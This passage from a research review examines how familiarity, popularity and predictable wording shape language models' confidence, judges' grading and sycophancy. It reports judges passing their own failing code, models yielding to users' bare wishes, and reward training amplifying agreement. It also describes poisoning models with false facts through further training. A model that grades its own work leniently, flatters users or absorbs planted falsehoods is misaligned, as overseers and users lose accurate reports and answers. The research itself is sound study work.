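In another version, the right answer was "None of the above", and the other options were one famous name and two obscure ones. Models chose "None of the above" 11% of the time and the famous name 34% of the time. The two obscure names received the remaining 55%, or about 27% each. If fame had made no difference, each name would have received about 30%. The models' main problem was therefore that they usually chose a name when none was correct, with only a modest preference for the famous one.

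Abdallah and colleagues also developed a correction that lowers the probability of popular options. It raised average accuracy in the trap version from 43.8% to 75.8%, but always choosing the least popular option would score 100% there. When the wrong answers were random, the correction added about 7 points.

Fame can even make a wrong answer easier to reject. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions with two scientists as candidate answers. The models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two. The error rate was 8.2% instead of 13.5% for one GPT model, and 17.4% instead of 34.2% for one Claude model. Models have probably learned enough about famous scientists to rule out those who do not fit the question.

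### Confidence in well-known answers

In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) had six models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, write their own answers to 26,430 questions instead of choosing from a list. The questions asked who directed a film, who performed a song or where a basketball player was born. The researchers measured confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens.

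They measured the popularity of a film, person or place by the number of Wikipedia pages about it in different languages. They also counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject of the question and the answer, such as a film and a director. This second measure reflects how closely the two are associated rather than how famous either is.

Depending on the topic, roughly 40% to 70% of GPT-3.5's wrong answers were more popular than the right ones. If popularity had no effect, one might expect about half.

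| Median popularity when GPT-3.5 was wrong | Films | Songs | Basketball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 21 | 31.5 | 75 |
| GPT-3.5's answer | 5 | 39 | 186 |

When the models named the wrong film director, that director was typically less well known than the right one. The tendency towards popular answers was strongest for players' birthplaces, where GPT-3.5 kept naming the same well-known cities. A large city is a sensible guess for an unknown birthplace, because more people are born there. Such a guess should come with low confidence, but the models' average confidence in wrong answers across the three topics was 76.5%.

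Among wrong answers, confidence was higher when the answer was more closely associated with the question. After accounting for the other two popularity measures, the rank correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.50 for films and from 0.14 to 0.66 for songs, but were close to zero for basketball. These correlations were no weaker in the larger Qwen2.5 models. On film questions, confidence also rose with the answer's own popularity in five of the six models (0.19 to 0.31), but fell slightly in the sixth, GPT-3.5 (−0.11).

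A perfectly calibrated model could show correlations like these, so they do not show that the models gave popular answers too much weight. If such a model assigns 80% confidence to answers that are closely associated with the question and 30% to the rest, it will be wrong on a fifth of the closely associated answers and will be more confident in those errors than in its other errors. Ni and colleagues describe their findings as correlational.

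They then trained a small network to estimate the probability that an answer was right from the model's token confidence and the popularity measures. With all three measures, average confidence in wrong answers fell from 76.5% to 25.4%. To find out how much popularity contributed, they also trained a network on token confidence alone.

| Information used | Expected calibration error | Answers correctly sorted into right and wrong |
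|---|---|---|
| Token confidence, uncorrected | 35.6 points | 77.1% |
| Token confidence, corrected | 5.2 points | 77.1% |
| Token confidence and association | 5.0 points | 82.6% |
| Token confidence and all three measures | 5.0 points | 83.7% |

Nearly all the improvement in calibration came from rescaling the model's confidence, which requires no information about popularity. Adding popularity did make it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones.

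### When popularity is a good guide

The correction worked because a close association between question and answer usually means the answer is right. On film questions, association alone sorted 87.6% of answers correctly, compared with 81.9% for token confidence. Such associations are therefore useful evidence, even though relying on them sometimes leads a model to name a film's producer instead of its director.

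Models also answer questions about well-known subjects more accurately because their training text contains more about them. On film questions, Llama 3 8B's accuracy correlated at 0.20 with the film's popularity and at 0.22 with the association between the film and its real director, after accounting for the other measures. The correlation with the director's own popularity was −0.02. A familiar question is therefore a much stronger reason for a model to be confident in its answer than a famous name in the answer.

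Suppose a model answers only when it recognises the name in the question. If it would be right on 80 of 100 questions about people it recognises and 5 of 100 about people it does not, this rule gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. It also prevents 95 wrong answers but loses 5 right ones. The rule fails on questions about obscure details of a famous person's life, because the model can recognise the name without knowing the detail.

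### How a known name stops a model from declining

Some models seem to follow a rule of this kind. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of recognition inside Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate signals, most of them inactive at any moment. They counted a player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

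One signal was active almost only for known names and another almost only for unknown ones, whatever the type of name. "LeBron James" and the song title "Yellow Submarine" activated the known-name signal. The invented player "Wilson Brown", "Turquoise Submarine" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the unknown-name signal.

To test whether these signals affect behaviour, the researchers altered them while Gemma 2 2B answered questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name signal made the model decline almost every time, and removing that signal from the model made refusals much less frequent. Strengthening the known-name signal reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent a birth date for Wilson Brown. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

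The known-name signal also affected what Gemma reported about its own knowledge. When the researchers asked whether it was sure it knew a particular player or film, Gemma leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Strengthening the signal pushed it slightly further in that direction. This is causal evidence that recognition can raise a model's stated confidence, though the effect was small and the researchers produced it artificially.

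Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a chat, signals for being unable to answer seem to be active by default. When the user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, signals for a known name and a known answer suppress these default signals, and the model answers "Basketball". When the user asks about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, the default signals stay active and the model responds that it cannot find a record of him. When the researchers artificially switched on the known-answer signals for the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport.

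The mechanism can misfire when a name is familiar to the model but the particular fact is not. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Some of the known-name and known-answer signals were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these signals strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined without any intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

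This resembles the false fame effect, in which people mistake a familiar name for a famous one, but Karpathy's name is familiar because he is well known. The error is closer to the one in Reder and Ritter's arithmetic experiment, where familiar numbers gave people a false feeling of knowing. To test for false fame more directly, researchers could add an invented name to irrelevant lists, in the context or in training text, and measure whether the unknown-name signal weakens.

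It is unclear how much of the model's behaviour this mechanism explains. Lindsey and colleagues studied only a few prompts in detail, and their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also had to alter the signals strongly to change the answers, and strengthening the unknown-name signals did not make the model decline the question about Jordan.

Models also have other information about whether they are likely to be right. In an earlier Gemma model, Ferrando and colleagues found a signal related to uncertainty that was active before the answer began. It correctly ranked about 73% of pairs containing one correct and one incorrect answer. However, some models almost never decline to answer. When asked about little-known names, one group of models in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) often answered that they did not know them, while another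 always wrote a confident-looking biography.

### Falsehoods in further training

Further training can make a false claim familiar too. Churina and colleagues continued training four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on text about 52 facts. Each fact had a false version, such as that the tiger is the fastest animal instead of the cheetah, or that gold has atomic number 78 instead of 79. The passages imitated encyclopedia articles, news reports, forum posts and other kinds of writing, and the researchers varied the share that contained the false versions.

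| False share of the training text | False answers after training |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55%, and up to about 64% |

False answers rose roughly in proportion to the share of false text, by about six percentage points for every ten-point increase. On individual facts, a model would keep preferring the right answer for a long stretch of training and then switch quickly. When all the text was false, a visible shift began after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps.

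Churina and colleagues measured the strength of a model's preference as:

preference = log P(right answer | question) − log P(false answer | question)

A negative value means the model scores the false answer higher. They also compared the scores for just the first token of each answer. In the 3-billion-parameter model, after training on entirely false text, the average difference was about −7.3, which corresponds to odds of about 1,500 to 1 in favour of the false answer.

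They conclude that the false versions replaced the facts instead of making the models more uncertain, because the share of ambiguous answers stayed at about 25% to 35%. But they counted any answer that matched neither version as ambiguous, including answers in the wrong format. This share is also a poor measure of uncertainty, since a model can clearly give one version even when it assigns it only a slightly higher probability than the other.

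The effect went beyond copying a sentence. In the early stages, models could write coherent justifications for their false answers. Correct answers also became less common when the questions were in Russian, though the models gave more ambiguous answers than they did in English. The original facts had not disappeared entirely, since restoring the original model's activity at a single layer could bring back the preference for the right answer in up to 56.8% of cases.

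The researchers compare this to the illusory truth effect, but their experiment does not separate repetition from evidence. A language model learned that cheetahs are the fastest animals because its training text stated this. If all the new text states that tigers are, training should change the model's answer. Increasing the share of false text also reduced the amount of true text, so the results do not isolate the effect of the number of repetitions. Researchers could keep the ratio of true to false passages fixed and vary how often each passage appears. They could also label every false passage as false and test whether the model still comes to prefer the false claims.

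### True claims among invented ones

The familiarity of the surrounding text can affect whether a model continues to accept a true claim. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, 21 open models judged whether statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India" were true, false or neither. They judged each statement alone and then again after 100 other statements. Some of those came from well-known fiction (Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean), and others used invented names (Norminsk is in Jamoates). The table shows the median share of true statements that models called true the first time but not the second.

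| Statements in the context | City locations | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, with spelling patterns like those of the true and false statements | 51% | 49% |
| Invented, with spelling patterns like those of the fictional statements | 53% | 67% |
| Well-known fiction | 27% | 34% |
| Well-known fiction, only claims that are true in the story | 17% | 29% |

Unfamiliar statements disturbed the models' judgments more than familiar fiction did, even when the spelling patterns were similar. The models judged the same claims in every condition, so this result does not show that familiar claims seem truer to them. A model that has just read 100 statements about places it does not recognise might reasonably treat the next place as invented too. If it recognises Bikini Bottom as part of a cartoon, it has less reason to judge a statement about India false.

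In an exploratory analysis, rare or obscure concepts were a recurring theme among the true statements that 15 of the 21 models stopped accepting, which suggests that a claim's familiarity may matter. Researchers could test this by measuring the surprisal of each true statement beforehand and checking whether it predicts which ones a model abandons. They would also need to account for how much the model knows about each subject, because a model with little evidence for a claim should give it up more easily.

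## Model judges and predictable wording

A claim can also be familiar because of its wording. A model can easily predict a sentence that resembles text from training, even if that exact sentence wasn't in the training data. Most research on whether models favour such wording has been on model judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. Developers use them to rank chatbots and choose training data.

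Researchers typically give a model judge a question and two answers, labelled A and B. As in Schuster and colleagues' experiment, they measure its preference from the probabilities it assigns to the two letters and average the results over both orders of the answers.

### Low-perplexity answers

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) examines why some model judges overrate their own answers. The study used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they had preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they had preferred the other model's answer. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges tested.

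A gap like this can appear without any bias. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 90 of 100 pairs, the judge always picks the better answer, and people pick the worse one 10% of the time. People then prefer GPT-4's answer in 82 pairs, and the judge agrees with them in 81 of those (99%). They prefer the other answer in 18 pairs but are wrong in 9 of them, so the judge agrees with them only 50% of the time, a gap of 49 points.

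Wataoka and colleagues suspected that judges favour their own answers because those answers are easy for them to predict. For each pair of answers, they calculated the judge's perplexity for both, sorted the pairs into bins by the difference, and compared how often the judge and people chose answer A in each bin. In four of the six open models, the judge favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. Four models also treated equally predictable answers much the same whether or not they had written one of them. In a further test, the choices of Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also depended more on perplexity than people's did.

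Wataoka and colleagues concluded that model judges favor their own outputs because they favor familiar text. They show the effect only as curves and don't give a single number for its size. They also couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so the test doesn't cover the judge with the largest self-preference gap.

### Better answers can be more predictable

Comparing judges with people is meant to allow for the possibility that good answers are also predictable, in which case people should favour them too. But this works only if judges and people are equally good at spotting the better answer. Suppose the better answer is the more predictable one in 70% of pairs. A judge that ignores predictability and picks the better answer 80% of the time will pick the predictable one in this share of pairs:

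0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%

People who pick the better answer 65% of the time will pick the predictable one in 56% of pairs. The judge therefore seems to favour predictable wording more than people do, even though neither takes predictability into account. This explanation is less likely to apply to the older, smaller judges, which were probably no better than people at recognising good answers.

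The same problem affects comparisons between model families. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families compare answers from all four. On average, an answer received 6.7 percentage points more support from its own family's judge than from the others. Answers were also more predictable to judges from the same family, with a perplexity of about 2, compared with about 4 for other answers.

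When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their regression, the advantage of same-family answers shrank from 35% higher odds of winning to 12%. They warn that this does not mean predictability caused the difference. Something else, such as shared training data, could make a family's judges both better at predicting its answers and more likely to choose them. Accounting for human quality ratings did not reduce the family effect, but the two raters agreed on only about two-thirds of the pairs.

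A causal test would have to change predictability while keeping quality the same. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tried to create suitable pairs of short stories with Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. They tried three methods of making one story in each pair less predictable, and scored samples from two of the methods for coherence from 1 to 5 without knowing which story was which.

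| Method | Average rise in surprisal per token | Coherence of less predictable stories | Coherence of the stories paired with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for an improbable story | −0.03 | – | – |
| Raising the temperature | +0.77 | 2, 3, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Pairing ordinary stories that differed in predictability | +0.18 | 4.5, 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3.5, 4, 3 |

Asking for an improbable story did not work, and the other methods produced some incoherent stories. In one, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, has not existed for centuries. The researchers preferred the more predictable story in six of the eight pairs they read. They did not run any judge on these stories, because a judge that preferred the predictable ones might have been right to do so.

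Their main experiment found little sign that training increases judges' preference for predictable writing. They tracked two 7-billion-parameter models, Zephyr and OLMo-2, through the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Zephyr's stories became about 24% less surprising per token, as measured by a model from the other family, and OLMo-2's became 7% to 9% less surprising. But when the models judged which of two stories was better, their estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by less than one percentage point. The data are also consistent with an increase of up to about five points when the stories differed greatly in predictability.

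Even before this training, OLMo-2 favored the more predictable story by only about two points in an average pair. Zephyr slightly favored the less predictable story on the main measure. However, the stories in each pair came from different stages of training, so Nik Khah and Bahreini could not separate the effect of predictability from that of other changes in the writing.

### Recognising one's own answers

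Judges' errors are easier to identify when a program can check the answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models grade answers against yes-or-no criteria. In LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the criterion was whether code passed a particular test. In IFEval, it was whether a reply followed an instruction such as avoiding commas. The researchers looked only at criteria that an answer had failed, and calculated:

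self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that a judge marks as passed ÷ average share of other families' failures that it marks as passed

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5 had by far the highest ratio on LiveCodeBench, about 20. As a judge, it marked as passed 38% of the tests its own code had failed, but only 1.9% of those that code from other model families had failed.

If predictability explains self-preference, the ratio should fall to 1 among answers that are equally easy to predict. For nine open models, Pombal and colleagues sorted the answers into four groups by the judge's perplexity. Only the lowest-perplexity group contained enough of the judges' own answers for a reliable comparison. They separately asked each judge whether it had written an answer, and split its own answers by whether it recognised them. The table also includes HealthBench, a set of medical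 conversations for which a majority vote of five models was used in place of the correct verdict.

| Question set | Ratio for lowest-perplexity answers | Ratio for own answers the judge recognised | Ratio for own answers it did not recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

On LiveCodeBench, judges still showed clear self-preference among the most predictable answers, which is evidence that perplexity is not the whole explanation. On HealthBench, very little self-preference remained among those answers. The IFEval result fits the perplexity explanation better, because the overall ratio was about 1.1 and the excess disappeared in the lowest-perplexity group. However, the groups are broad, so a judge's own answers may still have been easier to predict than others in the same group.

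Recognition separated the cases much better on LiveCodeBench, where judges that didn't recognise their own code graded it more harshly than other models' code. But a model might recognise its own text partly because the text is easy for it to predict, and Pombal and colleagues did not test recognition with perplexity held fixed. A simpler possible cause of self-preference on code is that a model misunderstands a problem in the same way when writing a solution and when grading it, and so accepts its own mistake.

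### The same answer in another language

Translation changes an answer's wording without changing whether it is correct. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had seven judges choose between a right and a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, with one answer in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. They told the judges in the prompt to ignore the language. When the question was in English, most judges were more accurate if the right answer was also in English, so they favoured English answers, right or wrong.

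The researchers then tested whether the judges favoured English simply because they found it easier to predict. They reported detailed results for M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained to judge in several languages. Its preference for an answer correlated with the difference in perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity explained 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge favoured an English answer more if the competing answer was in Chinese than if it was also in English. Language explained the most variation beyond perplexity for languages with little training text, such as Yoruba.

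Even this modest correlation may not be causal, since a judge's knowledge of the right answer could both lower that answer's perplexity and lead the judge to choose it. But perplexity may also matter more than it appears to. To measure it, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite the answers in each judge's own style, and they point out that errors in the rewriting could make perplexity look less important and language more important. Perplexity per token is also hard to compare between languages, because models often split words in less common languages into more tokens.

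Some of the language bias may reflect poor understanding rather than mistaking easy wording for truth. Two of the judges did little better than chance in Yoruba and Swahili, even when both answers were in the same language. It is reasonable for a judge to be unsure of an answer it cannot understand.

### How training could pass on a taste for familiar wording

Developers often train chat models to produce answers that a reward model scores highly, so reward models' preference for common words, described earlier, could spread to the chat models. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* found that preference by testing every token in each reward model's vocabulary, up to about 256,000, as a one-word answer. When the prompt asked for the "greatest" thing ever, eight of the ten models favoured common words, and five still did after the researchers adjusted for positive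 words being more common. However, one model gave one of its highest scores to "sonder", an obscure word coined in 2012.

The researchers suspect that reward models inherit the preference from the language models they are built on. Those language models learned to give common words high probabilities, and this tendency may partly carry over into the reward models' scores. As related evidence, *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models ranked answers from the language model they were built on slightly higher than other reward models did, even when its researchers separated the reward models by training data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) suggests that reward models may also learn to favour the styles of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, whose answers are common in the reward models' training data.

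People's preferences are another possible source. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that people who compare answers for training data systematically favour familiar text. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), they do so even when the answers are equally correct. Even a reward model that learned their preferences perfectly would therefore score conventional answers higher.

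A small preference in the scores can make a large difference to what a model writes. In a common form of this training, developers penalise the chat model for moving away from its original probabilities. The best trade-off between score and penalty is:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score ÷ β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty, and ∝ means "proportional to". Suppose the score includes a bonus of α times the logarithm of the old probability, so that more predictable answers score higher. Among answers that are otherwise equally good, the result becomes:

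new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β)

If α equals β, training squares the old probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%.

| Answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Most familiar | 60% | 78% |
| Less familiar | 30% | 20% |
| Least familiar | 10% | 2% |

If these are three ways of wording the same fact, the model only becomes less varied. But if they are different answers and the people rating them can't tell which is right, a common misconception could rise from 60% to 78% without any new evidence, and the model's token confidence in it would rise too. None of these studies tested this for false claims. The story experiment suggests training can make a model's writing more predictable without noticeably changing its judgments.

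### Better and truer

A judge can prefer an answer without believing it is more accurate. In one Chatbot Arena conversation, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first explained that it could not see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5 just gave the list. GPT-4 preferred its own answer and the human preferred GPT-3.5's, but they disagreed about style rather than about which things are blue.

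Clear writing is often easy to predict, so predictable wording can also be a good reason to rate an answer's quality more highly, though not to think the answer is true. Higher quality ratings for predictable text are therefore closer to the mere exposure effect than to the illusory truth effect. The code and multiple-choice experiments come closer to testing judgments of truth because their answers can be wrong. But the code experiment compared answers by different models rather than different wordings of the same answer, and the multiple-choice judges chose the "better" answer rather than rating how likely each was to be true.

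Kim and Kang's experiment with names and aliases is more relevant to judgments of truth, because models reported different confidence in two correct forms of the same answer. A fuller test would reword whole claims without changing their content, much as psychologists changed the colour of statements. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used a similar method to study judgments of quality, creating pairs of answers that differed in one surface feature, such as length, and were otherwise as similar as possible.

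To test whether wording affects truth judgments, researchers could ask a model, in separate conversations, how likely it is that "Magpies can count to nine" is true and that "Nine is a number to which magpies can count" is true. They could do the same for plain and awkward versions of the denial. If the model gave 50% to both awkward versions but 55% to both plain ones, its probabilities for the plain claim and its denial would total 110%. Evidence about magpies could not explain that, because evidence for the claim is evidence against its denial.

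## Sycophancy and claims repeated in conversation

Suppose a user tells a model five times that magpies can count to nine, and the model then agrees. It may agree because training rewarded it for pleasing users, because it treats the user's word as evidence, or because the claim has become familiar. Researchers can separate these explanations by changing who makes the claim, who will see the answer and how often the claim appears.

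| Change to the conversation | If approval explains it | If evidence explains it | If familiarity explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert makes the claim instead of the user | Less agreement | More agreement | No change |
| The user will not see the answer | Less agreement | No change | No change |
| The user restates the claim | Perhaps more, since the user clearly cares | Almost no change | More agreement |
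| The claim reappears in a spelling exercise | No change | No change | More agreement |

### Who makes the claim

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, varied the speaker and the audience. They tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and kept the questions each model answered correctly. They then added a sentence supporting the wrong option that another model, Llama-3.3-70B, ranked most plausible. The sentence came from the user ("I believe the answer is C"), a friend, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources that agreed, or a lookup tool.

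Every kind of source led the models to change some answers. Credible sources changed far more answers than the user did, so approval-seeking alone cannot explain the changes. The user had more influence than a third party with no credentials, such as the friend, so it still mattered somewhat that the claim came from the user. When the user and a professor supported different wrong options in the same prompt, models that changed their answer switched to the professor's option more often than to the user's.

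The models also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. How much they should do so depends on the number of options. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten, so if a source is right with probability p and spreads its errors evenly over nine wrong options, its suggestion should multiply the odds of the suggested answer against the model's own by:

p ÷ [(1 − p) ÷ 9]

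A suggestion should multiply the odds of the suggested answer against the model's own by 2.25 if the source is right 20% of the time, by 9 if it is right 50% of the time, and by 81 if it is right 90% of the time. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 90% and the suggested one 5%, which is odds of 1 to 18. The model should keep its own answer with the 20% and 50% sources, but the 90% source makes the suggested answer 4.5 times as likely as its own. Following a reliable source to a wrong answer can therefore be reasonable, given the information the model had. Following a bare "I believe the answer is C" is harder to defend, unless users are usually right when they disagree with the model.

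### Who sees the answer

To test the effect of the audience, Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see the answer and could reply, or that only an independent grader would see it. In both cases, they told models that the score depended only on factual accuracy. When the user suggested a wrong option, models chose it more often, and the increase was about the same whether or not the user would see the answer.

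The models might have ignored the instructions about the audience, so the researchers used comprehension questions and a second task to check that the models understood the audience and could act on it. In this task, a model could choose RELAY, which earned points only if the user received the response, or SAFE, which earned a fixed number of points. With 0.8 points for RELAY and 0.4 for SAFE, for example, the better choice depended on whether the user would receive the response.

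The result is good evidence that these models do not adjust their factual answers to please a user who is watching. It is weaker evidence about how they came to defer to users, because training that rewarded agreement could have left them with a habit of agreeing even when there is no user to please.

### Wishes, beliefs and arguments

The same study contains some evidence of accommodation in two older open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In some prompts the user expressed only a wish, such as "I really want the answer to be B". In others the user stated a belief or gave an empty argument, such as that B "is supported by eliminating the alternatives". The table shows how often the models gave up a correct answer, with and without an instruction not to be overly agreeable and to check the user's claims. The figures combine prompts that supported a wrong option with matching prompts that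 cast doubt on the right one.

| What the user expressed | Llama | Llama with instruction | Qwen | Qwen with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wish | 57.7% | 4.3% | 73.6% | 41.8% |
| A belief | 57.6% | 29.5% | 50.6% | 48.9% |
| An empty argument | 89.7% | 79.2% | 72.1% | 70.1% |

A wish is no evidence about the answer, yet it changed as many of Llama's answers as a belief did, and more of Qwen's. The models may have been accommodating the user, or treating the wish as an instruction about what to say. The instruction against agreeableness removed most of the effect of wishes in Llama and much of it in Qwen, but had little effect on responses to arguments. Both models therefore seem to have yielded to wishes and to apparent reasons in different ways. (The arguments came in a follow-up message and the wishes and beliefs came with the question, which could account for some of the difference.)

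### Resisting users and resisting experts

A model that rarely defers to users may simply be reluctant to change its answers. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted the same answer when it came from the user and when it came from a source described as trustworthy. The model had first answered half of the questions wrongly, and for those questions the suggested answer was correct.

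| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted the credible source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

By the usual measure, Opus 5 is much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5. But it also rejected most suggestions from credible sources, including ones that would have corrected its mistakes. Sonnet 5 accepted almost every suggestion, but a credible source still multiplied its odds of adopting an answer by about 14, compared with about 1.4 for Opus 5. These ratios are rough, because a small change in a rate as high as 98% changes the odds a lot.

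Opus 5 might resist every suggestion because it is surer of its initial answers. To rule out such differences between models, the researchers also compared each model with itself under prompts designed to reduce sycophancy. The prompts mentioned only the user, but they also made models less willing to follow credible sources. The declines in sycophancy and in willingness to follow credible sources had a correlation of 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in the two open models, where the researchers also tried altering internal activity.

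### Removing 1,000 weights

Shapira and colleagues then tested whether deferring to users and learning from reliable sources depend on the same parts of a model. They collected 512 examples in which each open model had yielded to a user and estimated how much each of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, contributed to those responses. The loss of a response is its total surprisal. Setting a weight w to zero changes the loss by approximately:

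−w × (rate at which the loss changes with w)

If w is 0.5 and the loss falls by 0.2 for each unit increase in w, the estimate is −0.5 × (−0.2), or 0.1. Removing that weight should therefore make the sycophantic response about 10% less probable. The researchers protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero. Each model has billions of weights, so they removed about one in ten million.

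Removing the selected weights reduced how often Llama yielded to the user from 57.4% to 37.5% on new questions that used wordings from the selection examples. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size and location left the rate at 57.4%. No score on tests of reading, knowledge or programming fell by more than four percentage points in either model. The models could still learn the meaning of arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt, so the removal had not made them ignore context in general.

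But they also learned less from reliable sources. The next table shows how much a claim changed the log-odds of the answer it named. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p ÷ (1 − p)).

| Claim | Llama, original | Llama, weights removed | Qwen, original | Qwen, weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User names a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source names a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
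| User names the right answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Reliable source names the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

Llama's response to a reliable source's correction shrank by 53%, while its response to a user's wrong suggestion shrank by 35%. In Qwen the reductions were 25% and 42%, so Llama lost considerably more useful updating than Qwen did.

Llama originally treated a user's unsupported claim as strong evidence. The shift of 5.59 multiplies the odds of an answer by about 270, which, for a question with four options, would be appropriate if the source were correct about 99% of the time.

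When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, 38.8% of the 1,000 weights in Llama and 30.2% in Qwen were the same as before. Repeating the original selection with new sycophancy examples recovered 84.7% and 69.9%, while selecting for plain factual recall recovered about 1%. Sycophancy and the use of reliable claims therefore share only part of their mechanism. Both sets of examples paired a sentence about an option with a list of options, so the shared weights might help evaluate evidence, or they might do something simpler, such as relate the sentence to the list.

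The removal did not consistently reduce flattering feedback on users' work or excessive validation of their moral views. Shapira and colleagues' account is therefore about factual sycophancy, and other forms may have different causes.

None of their conditions varied how often a claim appeared, so they did not test familiarity. Even the sentence saying that several independent sources agreed named the answer only once. "I don't think B is correct" mentions B just as "I believe the answer is B" does, but it lowered the log-odds of a correct B by 3.33 in Llama, so the doubt clearly outweighed any benefit from mentioning B. A small benefit could still exist, as it did for the students who called fewer listed names famous when they remembered where the names came from.

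### How training could reward agreement

The older explanation of sycophancy is that people prefer answers that agree with them, and that chat models pick up this preference through reward models. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023) found that, in answer comparisons Anthropic had collected for training, matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. The reward model they studied also favoured truthful answers, so agreement and accuracy could conflict.

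A newer analysis, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), scored how strongly answers in three collections agreed with the user and found a weaker preference.

| Collection | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Preferred answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's data) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
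| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Much of the preference for agreement was appropriate because the user's factual claim was valid. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap in favour of agreement was 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Whether human feedback rewards flattery therefore depends on who compares the answers and what they are asked to judge.

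Even a weak preference can have a large effect after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how much, using the formula from the previous section in which training reweights a model's original answers by their scores. Let p be the original share of answers that agree with a false belief, and give each answer the weight exp(strength × score), where strength is how hard training pushes towards high scores. The share of agreeing answers then changes by:

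p × (1 − p) × (average weight of agreeing answers − average weight of correcting answers) ÷ average weight of all answers

Agreement therefore increases whenever agreeing answers have a higher average weight than disagreeing ones. It changes little when p is close to zero, as it is when the model is already confident that the user is wrong.

The HH-RLHF figures illustrate the size of the effect. The preferred answer agreed more in 35.5 comparisons for every 24.9 in which it agreed less. Under a standard model of such choices, this implies that agreeing answers score about 0.35 higher (log(35.5 ÷ 24.9)).

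| Strength of training | Agreement, from 20% | Agreement, from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 42% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 60% | 5.6% |

These figures are only illustrative, because the HH-RLHF comparisons include both true and false claims, and people should prefer corrections more often when a claim is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia report that rewards often favoured agreement in their own experiments, and that this changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they tried.

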